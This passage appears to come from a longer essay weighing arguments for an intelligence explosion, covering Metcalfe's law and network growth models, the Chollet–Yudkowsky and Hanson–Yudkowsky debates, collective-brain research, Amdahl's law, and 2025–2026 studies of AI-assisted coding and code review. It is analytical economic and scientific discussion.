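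Zhang and Xu suggest that Reed's groups may explain the rise. A simpler explanation is that both companies learned to earn more from each user. Facebook's revenue per user rose from $8.97 in 2014 to $30.70 in 2020, and the fitted formulas treat all of that increase as an effect of network size. If a company's membership grows by 30% a year and its revenue per member grows at the same rate for unrelated reasons, its total revenue follows n² exactly, even if members gain nothing from one another. If revenue per member grows by 69% a year instead, total revenue follows n³.

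The problem is clearest in the last year of Tencent's data. From 2018 to 2019, its user count fell from 1.91 billion to 1.89 billion, while its revenue rose 19%, from $45.46 billion to $54.08 billion. Every formula in the table implies that revenue falls when users leave, so something other than size must have caused the increase.

Van Hove (2016), in *Metcalfe's Law and Network Quality*, had already warned that a growing variety of services could raise a social network's value. He used cost per user as a measure of quality, removed Tencent's revenue from unrelated business, and found that n² then fit the data better than the other formulas by an even clearer margin. When Zhang and Xu added the same measure of quality to the later data, the errors shrank, but some coefficients for n, n log n and n² turned negative, which makes no sense if size and quality are supposed to add value. Size,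 quality and revenue mostly rose together, so the effects of size and quality are hard to separate statistically.

Revenue is also a poor measure of what a network is worth to its members. Advertisers supplied 97.9% of Facebook's revenue in 2020, so it mainly reflects what companies pay to reach users and leaves out what users would have paid to reach each other. Facebook's cost per user also tripled, from $6.86 in 2014 to $20.30 in 2020, and n³ fits the total costs of both companies best. This fits poorly with Metcalfe's idea of critical mass, in which value outgrows cost because cost grows only in proportion to n.

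The formula that fits best varies by company. Zhang and Xu found that n log n fitted LinkedIn best in the earlier periods and n² in the later ones, while n² fitted the Chinese network Weibo best in all but one period. *Networks, Revenues and Enterprise Value* reports that n² fits Facebook but n fits Netflix, as one would expect, since Netflix subscribers pay for films and have little to do with each other.

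Gwern concludes in *Metcalfe's Law* that the data contradict Odlyzko and Tilly and that networks gain value much as Metcalfe guessed, although the constants are small and very large networks may suffer from their size. The first part of this conclusion goes too far. Revenue at two very successful companies grew much faster than their user numbers, but the data don't show how much of that growth came from connections between users. Isolating the effect of size would require comparing networks of different sizes that offer the same service at the same time.

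### From network value to runaway growth

Kurzweil's argument for faster and faster computing, described earlier, relies on money and researchers and does not need Metcalfe's law. Kelly thought n² underestimated a network's value, because people on a network can do more than talk in pairs. Metcalfe combined his law with Moore's law, the regular doubling of components on a chip, but used the combination to explain why ever smaller networks become worthwhile. None of these is an argument that network growth leads to a singularity. The calculation below illustrates how such an argument could work.

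Suppose that a network spends its value on attracting new members, and that each new member costs the same. Under Metcalfe's law, the number of members n then grows at the rate

dn/dt = kn²

where k is a constant. The solution, starting from n₀ members, is

n = n₀ / (1 − kn₀t)

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kn₀), where n becomes infinite, which is called a finite-time singularity. If a network of a million members starts out growing at 10% a year, kn₀ is 0.1 and the singularity is ten years away. Membership reaches two million after five years, four million after seven and a half, and ten million after nine.

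With Odlyzko and Tilly's formula, the equation is

dn/dt = kn ln n

where ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing both sides by n shows that ln n grows at the rate k ln n, so ln n itself grows exponentially. Membership is therefore a double exponential and never becomes infinite. The early difference from ordinary exponential growth is small. A network that starts with a million members and an initial growth rate of 10% a year has 2.8 million after ten years, compared with 2.7 million if the rate stays at 10%. After 50 years, it has about 413 million instead of 148 million.

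Odlyzko and Tilly's formula therefore rules out the infinite result but still gives the pattern that Kurzweil claims for computing. Any fixed power of n above 1, not just n², eventually reaches infinity. At the same initial growth rate of 10% a year, n³ takes five years, n√n takes 20 and n to the power of 1.1 takes 100.

The assumption about spending matters as much as the formula for value. If attracting members gets harder, so that four times the spending brings in only twice as many new members, the growth rate is proportional to the square root of the network's value. Under Metcalfe's law, value is proportional to n², so the growth rate is proportional to n and the network grows at an ordinary exponential rate.

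### Population, congestion and spam

The world's population limits how large a network of people can become. Facebook had 2.8 billion monthly users in 2020, when the world had just under 8 billion inhabitants, so its membership could not triple. Growing to 7.8 billion users would multiply its value by almost eight under Metcalfe's law and by about three under n log n. After that, its value could rise only if each connection became more valuable or the population grew.

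Metcalfe's own growth model includes such a ceiling. He described Facebook's membership with an S-shaped curve that he called the netoid, which rises slowly at first, climbs fastest when membership reaches half its maximum, and then flattens towards that maximum. Early estimates of the maximum can be far off. The 2015 study put it at 1.45 billion members for Facebook, but the company had nearly twice that many by 2020, and Zhang and Xu's later fit raised the estimate to 3.03 billion. For Tencent, the estimate fell from 2.61 billion to 2.18 billion. Growth still slowed at both companies.

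Networks can also become less useful to their existing members as they grow. Templeton argues that larger online communities attract more spam, quarrels and irrelevant messages, and that even the good messages become too many to read, since nobody can take in 500 well-reasoned opinions on one topic. He suggests that the risk of a quarrel may rise with the number of pairs of members, which grows roughly as n², the same rate at which Metcalfe said a network's value grows.

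Templeton also considers communities where people ask questions. If each member has a 1% chance of knowing an answer, independently of the others, the chance that at least one member knows it is 63% with 100 members and 99% with 500. Members who join after that barely raise this chance, but they ask more questions, and the people who know the answers may stop reading. Templeton expects the value of many networks to rise with size and then fall. Moderators and filters can let a network grow larger before its value peaks, and some networks may never reach that point. Metcalfe likewise suggested in 2006 that A, the value per connection, might decline once a network passes a certain size.

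### AI agents as members

Software could remove the limit that human population places on a network's size. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, can join a network as a member, and so can its copies. The number of members then depends on the supply of computation. If the network's value also funds more computation, the loop in the equations above no longer stops at 8 billion members.

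Congestion remains, however, because agents use computation to process messages. If every agent sends one message to every other agent in each round of work, a thousand agents have to process about a million messages, and ten thousand agents about 100 million. If processing messages takes up most of the computation, the number of agents that can run grows only with the square root of the computation available. Even if Metcalfe's law holds perfectly, a hundred times the computation then supports ten times as many agents and yields a hundred times the value, so value grows only in proportion to computation and there are no increasing returns. Agents can save computation by exchanging fewer messages, but this leaves most of the connections in Metcalfe's count unused.

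Templeton's point about redundant expertise applies especially to copies. Two copies of one model start with the same knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes, whereas two people usually know different things. A second copy may add little to the chance of answering a hard question, and a thousandth copy almost nothing. Agents with different training, tools or information can help each other more, so the value of the network depends on the variety of its members as well as their number.

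Copies of an agent that work on separate jobs can be very valuable, but their total output grows only in proportion to their number. For value to grow as Metcalfe's law predicts, each new agent would have to make all the existing ones more productive. An experiment could test this by giving groups of different sizes the same kind of task and the same computation per agent. If output per agent rises with group size, the agents benefit from one another, and if it stays level, the group produces no more than its members would separately.

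## Whether invention depends on a whole society rather than on single minds

Good's loop starts with one machine that designs a better one. Some critics doubt that any single mind has ever had that kind of inventive power. They argue that people invent by combining what others have discovered, with tools and money that others provided. If so, one improved mind cannot get far ahead of the society around it.

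François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argued that invention depends on a whole society rather than on single minds in his essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of the intelligence explosion idea, answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He set out to show only that Chollet's arguments fail to rule out an explosion, not that one will happen.

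### Chollet's premises and Yudkowsky's replies

Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. He argues that human intelligence is specialized for being human, as an octopus's is for being an octopus, and he doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and objected to drawing conclusions about AI from it.

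Yudkowsky's MIRI reply explains the objection with a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails that is about two thirds, and the same rule would have detected any other bias. Averaged over every possible sequence of tosses, it does no better than always guessing 50–50, because in most sequences past tosses don't help predict later ones. But the real world is full of patterns, and a method that detects more kinds of pattern is more general in practice. People, for example, also notice when heads and tails alternate, which Laplace's rule misses. Yudkowsky is right about this. In a world without patterns a whole civilisation couldn't learn anything either, so the theorem gives no reason to think that societies can invent and single minds can't.

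Chollet also thinks a mind's surroundings limit what it can do. A gifted person 10,000 years ago grew up with no writing and a language of perhaps 5,000 words, and had few ways to use the gift. Even today, people with very high IQs don't gain power or solve great problems in proportion to their IQs. Chollet therefore expects a superhuman brain in a human body would achieve no more than a smart person does now. Yudkowsky replies that people are too alike to test this, since nobody has a brain 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than anyone else's. He points instead to chimpanzees, which differ from us more and live on the same planet, yet don't build rockets, however smart they are for their species.

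Chollet's central premise is that invention is the work of a whole civilisation. Billions of people, working over thousands of years with books, mathematics and computers, may eventually produce a superhuman AI. No person could do that alone, and he concludes that no AI could build its own superior alone either. According to Yudkowsky, this argument requires a general rule that no single agent gets much further than civilisation on a problem that civilisation has worked hard on. Deep Blue was already an exception in chess. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero was another in Go, where it passed the best human players after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky also mentions an online game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated in a forum, led by four chess masters.

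These examples are weaker evidence than they seem because board games suit a lone learner unusually well. The rules are fixed, and a program can play millions of practice games and find out at once who won, whereas someone who designs a drug has to wait for a trial. Kasparov's win shows how badly thousands of people pool their thinking during one game, but it doesn't mean he could have reached his level without the generations of earlier players he learned from.

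Finally, Chollet argues that self-improvement is already common and doesn't explode. Better manufacturing robots help make better manufacturing robots, and scientific results help scientists find more results. Yet he judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics moves little faster than it did in 1920. He attributes this to bottlenecks that appear elsewhere. For instance, as knowledge grows, researchers take longer to train and their fields get narrower. He concludes that self-improving systems cannot sustain exponential progress.

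Yudkowsky correctly answers that the growth of the world economy refutes Chollet's conclusion. He broadly accepts Chollet's account of recent science, but blames bureaucracy and the need for every newborn to learn everything from scratch. Neither can measure the pace of science very well, because it has no agreed unit, a problem chess ratings share. The record also provides little evidence about what faster minds would do, since scientists' brains have stayed the same throughout.

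In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but still run their experiments on today's kind of computers, and guesses that progress would be perhaps 50 times faster. If research alternates between thinking and waiting for results, a 50-fold gain requires that thinking take up about 98% of the time today. If it takes up half, progress doesn't quite double. Yudkowsky does expect the faster researchers to switch to smaller and quicker experiments, which would increase the gain. Chollet claims that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, so the two disagree about how much of the research time goes to thinking, which could be roughly measured.

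### Islands, toolkits and the collective brain

Anthropologists have studied Chollet's central premise in human societies. In *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016), Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich use the term "collective brain" for a society whose members learn from one another. Under this hypothesis, a group's technology depends more on how many people exchange ideas, and how freely, than on how clever the individuals are.

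Henrich had given the idea a formula in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). He modelled a group of N people who all try to copy its most skilled member. Most of them fall short, but a few do better than the person they copied, and a larger group has more of these lucky cases. In each generation, skill then changes by

change in skill = −α + β(0.58 + ln N)

where α is the typical loss in copying and β measures how much the results vary. If α is eight times β, the group needs about 1,700 people just to keep its skill from decaying, and if α is ten times β it needs more than 12,000. Above the threshold, further people help only logarithmically.

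Henrich's main case was Tasmania. Its few thousand inhabitants lost contact with Australia when the sea rose more than 10,000 years ago, and later seem to have given up bone tools and fishing. The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006 that their technology may simply have been adequate for where they lived.

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten island societies around the time of early European contact. They counted the kinds of tool each society used to get food from the sea. They included only marine tools because all ten societies fished, which made the islands easier to compare.

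| Society | Population | Contact with other islands | Kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | low | 13 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | low | 22 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | low | 24 |
| Yap | 4,791 | high | 43 |
| Lau Fiji | 7,400 | high | 33 |
| Trobriand | 8,000 | high | 19 |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | high | 40 |
| Manus | 13,000 | low | 28 |
| Tonga | 17,500 | high | 55 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | low | 71 |

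Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula and between five and six times as many kinds of tool. Across all ten societies, a power law with an exponent of about 0.27 fits best, so twice the population goes with about 21% more kinds of tool. Contact with other societies seems to matter too, since four of the five well-connected societies had more kinds of tool than the power law predicts for their population, and four of the five isolated ones had fewer. But ten societies are a small sample, and better tools may have led to larger populations, since better fishing tools can feed more people.

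In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues rejected the whole approach of explaining cultural complexity by population size. They pointed to studies of hunter-gatherers in which climate and the risk of going hungry, rather than population, predicted the complexity of toolkits. Henrich and colleagues replied that the headcount of a named group is often the wrong number to use, because hunter-gatherers trade and marry far beyond their own group. That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since anyone who finds no relationship may have counted the wrong population.

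Experiments avoid some of these problems. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 people build virtual tools in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at preserving the design of a complicated fishing net. Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) passed an image-editing task down ten "generations" of learners. Skill rose when each learner could study five predecessors, but not when they could study only one. More contact isn't always better. In a 2016 experiment by Derex and Boyd, groups of six searched for a remedy for a virus, and the partly connected groups made more progress than the fully connected ones, which tended to settle on the same solutions early.

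All these studies vary the number of human minds or the links between them. They support Chollet's claim that invention is social, but they don't test whether much better minds could make up for a smaller network.

The closest thing to such a test is a comparison with other apes. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantity and cause, but scored about twice as high on learning from others and reading their intentions. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson reads the research on human uniqueness as showing that culture and language came from several modest improvements in the brain. This weakens Yudkowsky's point about chimpanzees, because the first people with modern brains didn't build rockets either, and doing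 so took a very long accumulation of shared knowledge. But a modest change in brains was enough to start that accumulation, which chimpanzees in similar surroundings never began.

### A society of machines

Yudkowsky sees little difference between one machine mind and a hundred that act together. If invention takes a network, fast machines that copy one another could form one. In Henrich's formula, α is the skill lost through imperfect copying, which human groups can't avoid. Machines that copy perfectly would reduce α to zero, so even a small group of them could keep its skills and build on them. But progress in the formula also depends on β, the variation in what learners produce, and identical copies that all produce the same result have no better result to learn from.

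Such a society would still depend at first on human chip factories, power stations and laboratories. The MIRI reply tries to remove this dependence by supposing an AI that can design custom proteins and build its own biological machinery, after which it would need little from the human economy. If that is possible, Chollet's objection is much weaker. But the reply assumes that the AI can already solve a very hard physical problem mostly by thinking, which is close to what Chollet denies.

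### Hanson's case against a runaway project

Hanson reached a similar conclusion to Chollet's through economic history. He and Yudkowsky debated it on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008 and in person in 2011, and MIRI published the exchange as a book in 2013 (*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). "Foom" is their word for a sudden takeoff. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he disputes, in which a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds a big innovation in AI architecture and its system then improves rapidly. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson describes this as starting with a cheap, unnoticed project in a basement and gives a weekend as an example of how long the change might take.

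Yudkowsky, in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, argued that economic history is a poor guide to what would happen if an AI could rewrite its own design. People have improved their tools and methods for thousands of years, but the first farmers had the same prefrontal cortex that we have. Such an AI would change the intelligence doing the improving, so past growth curves would no longer apply. He could believe that a smaller change, such as drugs that added five IQ points at a time, would reduce the economy's doubling time only to about seven years.

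Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's theory was new and untested, and that it fitted the past badly. Yudkowsky had named writing and science among the innovations that sped up history. Hanson replied that few early farmers could write, that what they wrote did little for farming, and that scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large enough.

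Hanson argues more broadly that progress consists of many small innovations that spread widely. Suppose one project makes 1% of the world's improvements in AI and keeps them secret. After a year it is ahead by 1% of a year's progress, or about four days, and it still needs the other 99% from everyone else. *How Different AGI Software* argues that if human-level AI follows the usual pattern of software, many teams will build it, they will share a lot, and none will be far ahead. A lone takeoff requires an innovation much larger and more general than that pattern suggests. *What are reasonable AI fears* (Hanson, 2023) adds that large jumps, broadly useful techniques and long-kept secrets are each rare, and that an advance that combines all three is rarer still.

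Hanson's argument provides a strong starting estimate, but it can't rule out an exception. He counts farming and industry as breaks with what came before. The evidence on sharing between AI systems is mixed. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of their predictions, points out that people can combine some AI models by averaging their internal numbers, which favours Hanson's picture of systems that exchange what they have learned. A commenter replied that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch, as Yudkowsky would have expected.

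Another argument treats organisations as superhuman minds that already exist. In an e-mail discussion of Vinge's singularity by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Damien Sullivan noted that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet a company can build one. The podcast *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023) adds that firms improve only slowly. But this is weak evidence about machines that could be copied and sped up, because a firm can't copy its best engineer overnight or make her think a thousand times faster.

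Hanson proposed a better test in the discussion by Finney and colleagues. Yudkowsky had sketched a version of Good's loop in which computers as capable as people take over the work of making faster computers, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. Hanson replied that if more thinking speeds up hardware progress like this, population growth should have sped it up too. The world's population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time of computer speed hadn't fallen to match. He also doubted that twice as many hardware researchers would halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky answered that the loop was only an illustration of positive feedback and ignored gains in the quality of thought.

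### One project or the whole economy

For a lone system to take off, its share of the world's resources must grow. A project with one ten-thousandth of the world's resources must double about 13 more times than everyone else to match them. To do that in a year, it needs one extra doubling every four weeks. If its improvements spread and everyone else grows as fast, its share stays at one ten-thousandth, even if the whole economy doubles every month. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* reports that the motion of the 2011 debate concerned whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs.

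Hanson argued against that motion, but he still expects very fast growth. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his view that the world economy is likely to enter a transition within the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months or faster. An economy that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year, far above Nordhaus's 20% threshold.

The collective brain hypothesis gives little reason to doubt fast growth of the whole economy either. If societies invent, a society with billions of additional machine minds should invent more. Henrich's formula was made for small groups, but if it is extended to far larger ones and copying is perfect, it implies that going from 8 billion minds to 8 trillion raises the gain per generation by only about 30%. But a generation in the formula is one round of learning from others. Machines that completed a thousand rounds in the time people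 need for one would gain a thousand times as much per year, as long as they didn't have to wait for experiments, factories or customers.

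## How much computation and output people can use

Fast machine minds would still need customers, and for now those customers are people. People also check much of what machines produce and decide which inventions to develop. Their time, attention and incomes don't automatically grow with computing power, so as results improve, people's use of them may grow less than the singularity claim requires.

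### A fixed day and a slow intake

Information takes time to read even when it costs nothing to produce. Simon (1971) wrote in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". If a program writes a report for a few cents and 100 employees who earn $50 an hour each spend an hour reading it, the report costs their company about $5,000, and making the program a thousand times cheaper would save only a few cents.

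The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated how fast people process information while performing a task. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, they surveyed typing, movement, perception and memory and found rates of around 10 bits a second in all of them. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The rate counts only information that changes the outcome of the task, so how hard a typist hits the keys doesn't count if the text stays the same. A typist's rate is the number of characters per second times the average information in each character. English is so predictable that a character carries only about one bit, so someone who types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, produces about 10 bits a second.

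At 10 bits a second, a person processes 72 kilobytes in a 16-hour day, far less than one photograph on a phone. A faster connection to the brain might not help much. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that typing through an implant with a huge number of channels may eventually convey language about as fast as a phone call.

These figures limit how many answers people can use, but not how much computation goes into each one. A doctor who asks whether a tumour is malignant needs only a yes or no, but a computer may need trillions of operations to supply it. A three-day temperature forecast takes no longer to read than it did in 1972, although far more computation now goes into it. People also pay for sharper films and more realistic games, which a measure based on tasks doesn't count because they don't change what people do. A fixed day therefore doesn't limit the use of computation,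 but once people's days are full, extra computation has to make each answer better, and many answers improve slowly.

Software can also read on people's behalf. *Information and Attention* quotes Simon's test that such a system saves attention only if it absorbs more information that others used to receive than it produces. A program that replaces 100 pages with a five-page summary passes, unless staff still have to read the 100 pages to check the summary. Cheap computation makes it easier to write both summaries and the documents that need summarising, so the net effect depends largely on how far readers can trust the summaries.

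### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that the part of a program that can't run in parallel limits the gain from adding processors. Similarly, when people and machines share work, the part people do limits the gain from speeding up the machines.

Take a ten-hour job in which people need two hours and machines can speed up the other eight. If the machine part runs s times as fast, it takes 8/s hours, and the whole job takes 2 + 8/s hours. More generally, if p is the fraction of the job that machines speed up, the new time is (1 − p) + p/s of the old time. Dividing the old time by the new one gives Amdahl's law:

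speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). Here p is 0.8, so the job can never go more than five times as fast.

| Speed of the machine part | Time for the whole job | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10 hours | 1× |
| 2× | 6 hours | 1.7× |
| 10× | 2.8 hours | 3.6× |
| 100× | 2.08 hours | 4.8× |
| no limit | 2 hours | 5× |

Making the machine part ten times as fast saves more than seven hours. Making it ten times faster again saves only 43 minutes.

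But the limit is five only if people still spend two hours on each job. If automated checks halve that time, the limit rises to ten. If people can safely skip nine jobs out of ten, the average human time falls to 12 minutes per job and the limit rises to 50. If people need three hours because the machine's work is harder to check than a colleague's, the limit drops to 3.3.

Another answer, which the computer scientist John Gustafson gave in 1988, is that people with faster computers usually take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Amdahl's law limits how soon an engineer can finish choosing a bridge design, but an engineer who spends the same two hours on it may end up with a better bridge if the computer tests a million designs instead of ten.

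### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity within a year with the help of AI. The company measured productivity in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review, and merging adds it to the main code. Hao He, Agarwal and colleagues followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026).

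The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of that increase may have had nothing to do with AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output 1.46-fold by April 2026. About 12% of that gain came when developers first adopted the tools, and the rest built up with use.

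The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The exact size of the gain is less certain, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI put the average effect at 14% and 18%, and neither result is significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

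Reviewers had trouble keeping up. The company's number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month.

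This supports the claim that human attention becomes scarce once machines produce more. It also shows how a company can get around that scarcity. The company let machines do part of the checking, which made the human part of the job smaller, in terms of Amdahl's law. If every change had needed as much human attention as before, reviewers would have held output down.

It is less clear whether quality suffered. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. These measures would miss a flaw discovered a year later, and they don't show what the additional code was worth. The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with no limit on spending and many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects started in 2022 or later, but by about 12% in older ones,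 an increase that was not statistically significant.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on its main AI tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The figures leave out the cost of an older tool that some of this spending replaced. Even so, limited human time didn't stop the company from buying far more computation, although output rose much less than spending.

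Other developers seem to use AI mainly to make better use of their own attention. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of respondents had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% to decide which changes deserved the most attention. Only 13–23% had let AI generate review comments on its own. Almost all the respondents had some experience with AI review, so they may not be typical of developers.

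### From code to software that people use

Reviewed code still has to become a product that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied these later stages with data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, partly because developers in the same year might have been using AI without leaving a public trace.

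The tools belong to three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code while the developer supervises; and agents that complete whole tasks alone. Together they raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%. Developers worked on 50% more projects, and the number of software releases rose by 30%.

Comparing 180% with 30% somewhat exaggerates the gap. Demirer and colleagues did not estimate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these agents can't release software themselves. Without these agents, the rise in commits is about 140%. The separate effects of the other two generations show the same pattern.

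| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work that each stage adds, such as reviewing, testing and coordinating. They fitted a model to the autocomplete results and estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25 between one stage's output and the human effort at the next, which makes the two strong complements. By their estimates, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by at most 59%. Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies, where slow sectors limit output as human reviewers do in software.

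Supervised agents have already exceeded that ceiling, raising the number of files changed by 187%. Demirer and colleagues infer that these agents help with the later stages as well as with writing code. If so, the ceiling applies to a particular generation of tools and rises when machines take on another stage. But the model is very simple and its estimates come from only six numbers, so it could also be wrong.

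Part of the measured gain may come from timing, because developers tend to try new tools when they are about to be busy. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI. Months later, those developers still made 23% more commits than their matches, compared with 109% for users of supervised agents. The release figures also cover only developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption, so they omit people whom AI enabled to release software for the first time.

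App stores give a better view of those newcomers and their potential users. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly level between 2024 and 2025, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. New Chrome extensions increased from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026, while total downloads of new extensions fell, as they had before AI agents arrived.

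Fixed attention would produce this pattern, but so would a large number of poor apps, and the data are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps did not help people find software that suits them better, because so many attracted almost no users. That conclusion seems too strong, since an app that a baker builds to manage her orders may be worth a lot to her and never collect ten ratings. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, and it covers barely a year since agents became common.

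Organisations may need time to move people to the stages that now limit output. A team of ten might have eight people writing code and two reviewing it. If AI makes writing instantaneous and the two reviewers carry on as before, the team's output doesn't rise. If the eight writers become reviewers too, it rises fivefold, the limit given by Amdahl's law. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, Eastwood reports that Demirer recommends such changes, including smaller teams, more staff for merging and maintaining software, and AI that summarises meetings and simplifies approvals. The effects measured so far may therefore understate what the same tools can do once companies have reorganised.

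### More ideas than anyone can develop

Invention can run into a similar problem, because it is easier to think of possible inventions than to find out which ones work. In *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. He concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate ideas than by our ability to process an abundance of them.

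The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates his model with numbers. With n ideas there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs work, researchers who try them all gain 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are untried, and trying those adds about 60 more ideas. Growth seems slow at first, but there are 1.6 million untried pairs after five rounds and 153 million after six.

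If each test costs $1 million, testing 1.6 million pairs costs $1.6 trillion, less than 10% of US output in 2020. Testing 153 million costs $153 trillion, more than seven times that output. From then on, there are always more untried pairs than anyone can afford to test, so progress depends on how much a society can spend on research, not on the number of possible ideas. If a constant share of tests succeeds and pays for further tests, growth is exponential and no longer explosive.

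This is one explanation for why income per person in the United States has grown quite steadily for a century although the stock of ideas keeps increasing. But in Weitzman's model, growth can also become infinite if ideas become easier to combine as knowledge accumulates, or stop if they become harder to combine. So the outcome depends on how the cost and success rate of research change over time, and the number of possible combinations doesn't determine either of these.

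The economist Charles Jones also thinks that our ability to process combinations limits us, but he pays more attention to how good each one is. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through a version of his model in which the quality of a combination follows a bell curve centred on zero. On average, it takes two tries to improve on a quality of 0, about six to improve on 1, and more than three million to improve on 5. Jones shows that the explosive growth in combinations can offset this increasing difficulty and keep progress exponential. But his result assumes that people can sort through the combinations at no cost and do expensive research only on the promising ones. If sorting uses resources, progress slows.

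AI could do much of the sorting, but the economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl doubt that this can work indefinitely. The number of possible combinations of ideas, counting those of every size, grows as fast as the number of Reed's groups. 266 ideas can form about 10⁸⁰ combinations, too many for any machine to search. Inventors have never searched them all either, so how well a machine guesses which combinations to try matters much more than how many exist. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that useless combinations hardly ever enter an inventor's mind. Similarly, the researchers who found a nearly perfect route through 1.9 million cities checked only a minute fraction of the possible routes.

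Better guesses about which ideas to test can't keep growth accelerating on their own. If 1% of tests succeed today, choosing only tests that succeed would make research 100 times as productive, but the success rate couldn't rise after that. Sustained acceleration would require tests that keep getting cheaper, ideas that keep getting more valuable or research budgets that keep growing faster. Machines that run the tests themselves might provide some of these, and human researchers would then no longer set the limit.

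### Running out of wants

Output can also outgrow what people want. John Maynard Keynes, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only if meeting those needs puts them above others. He thought that growth might satisfy the absolute needs within a century. He expected living standards in the advanced countries to be four to eight times as high by 2030, and the working week to fall to about 15 hours. If many people came to prefer free time to more goods, they would choose to work less, and growth would slow.

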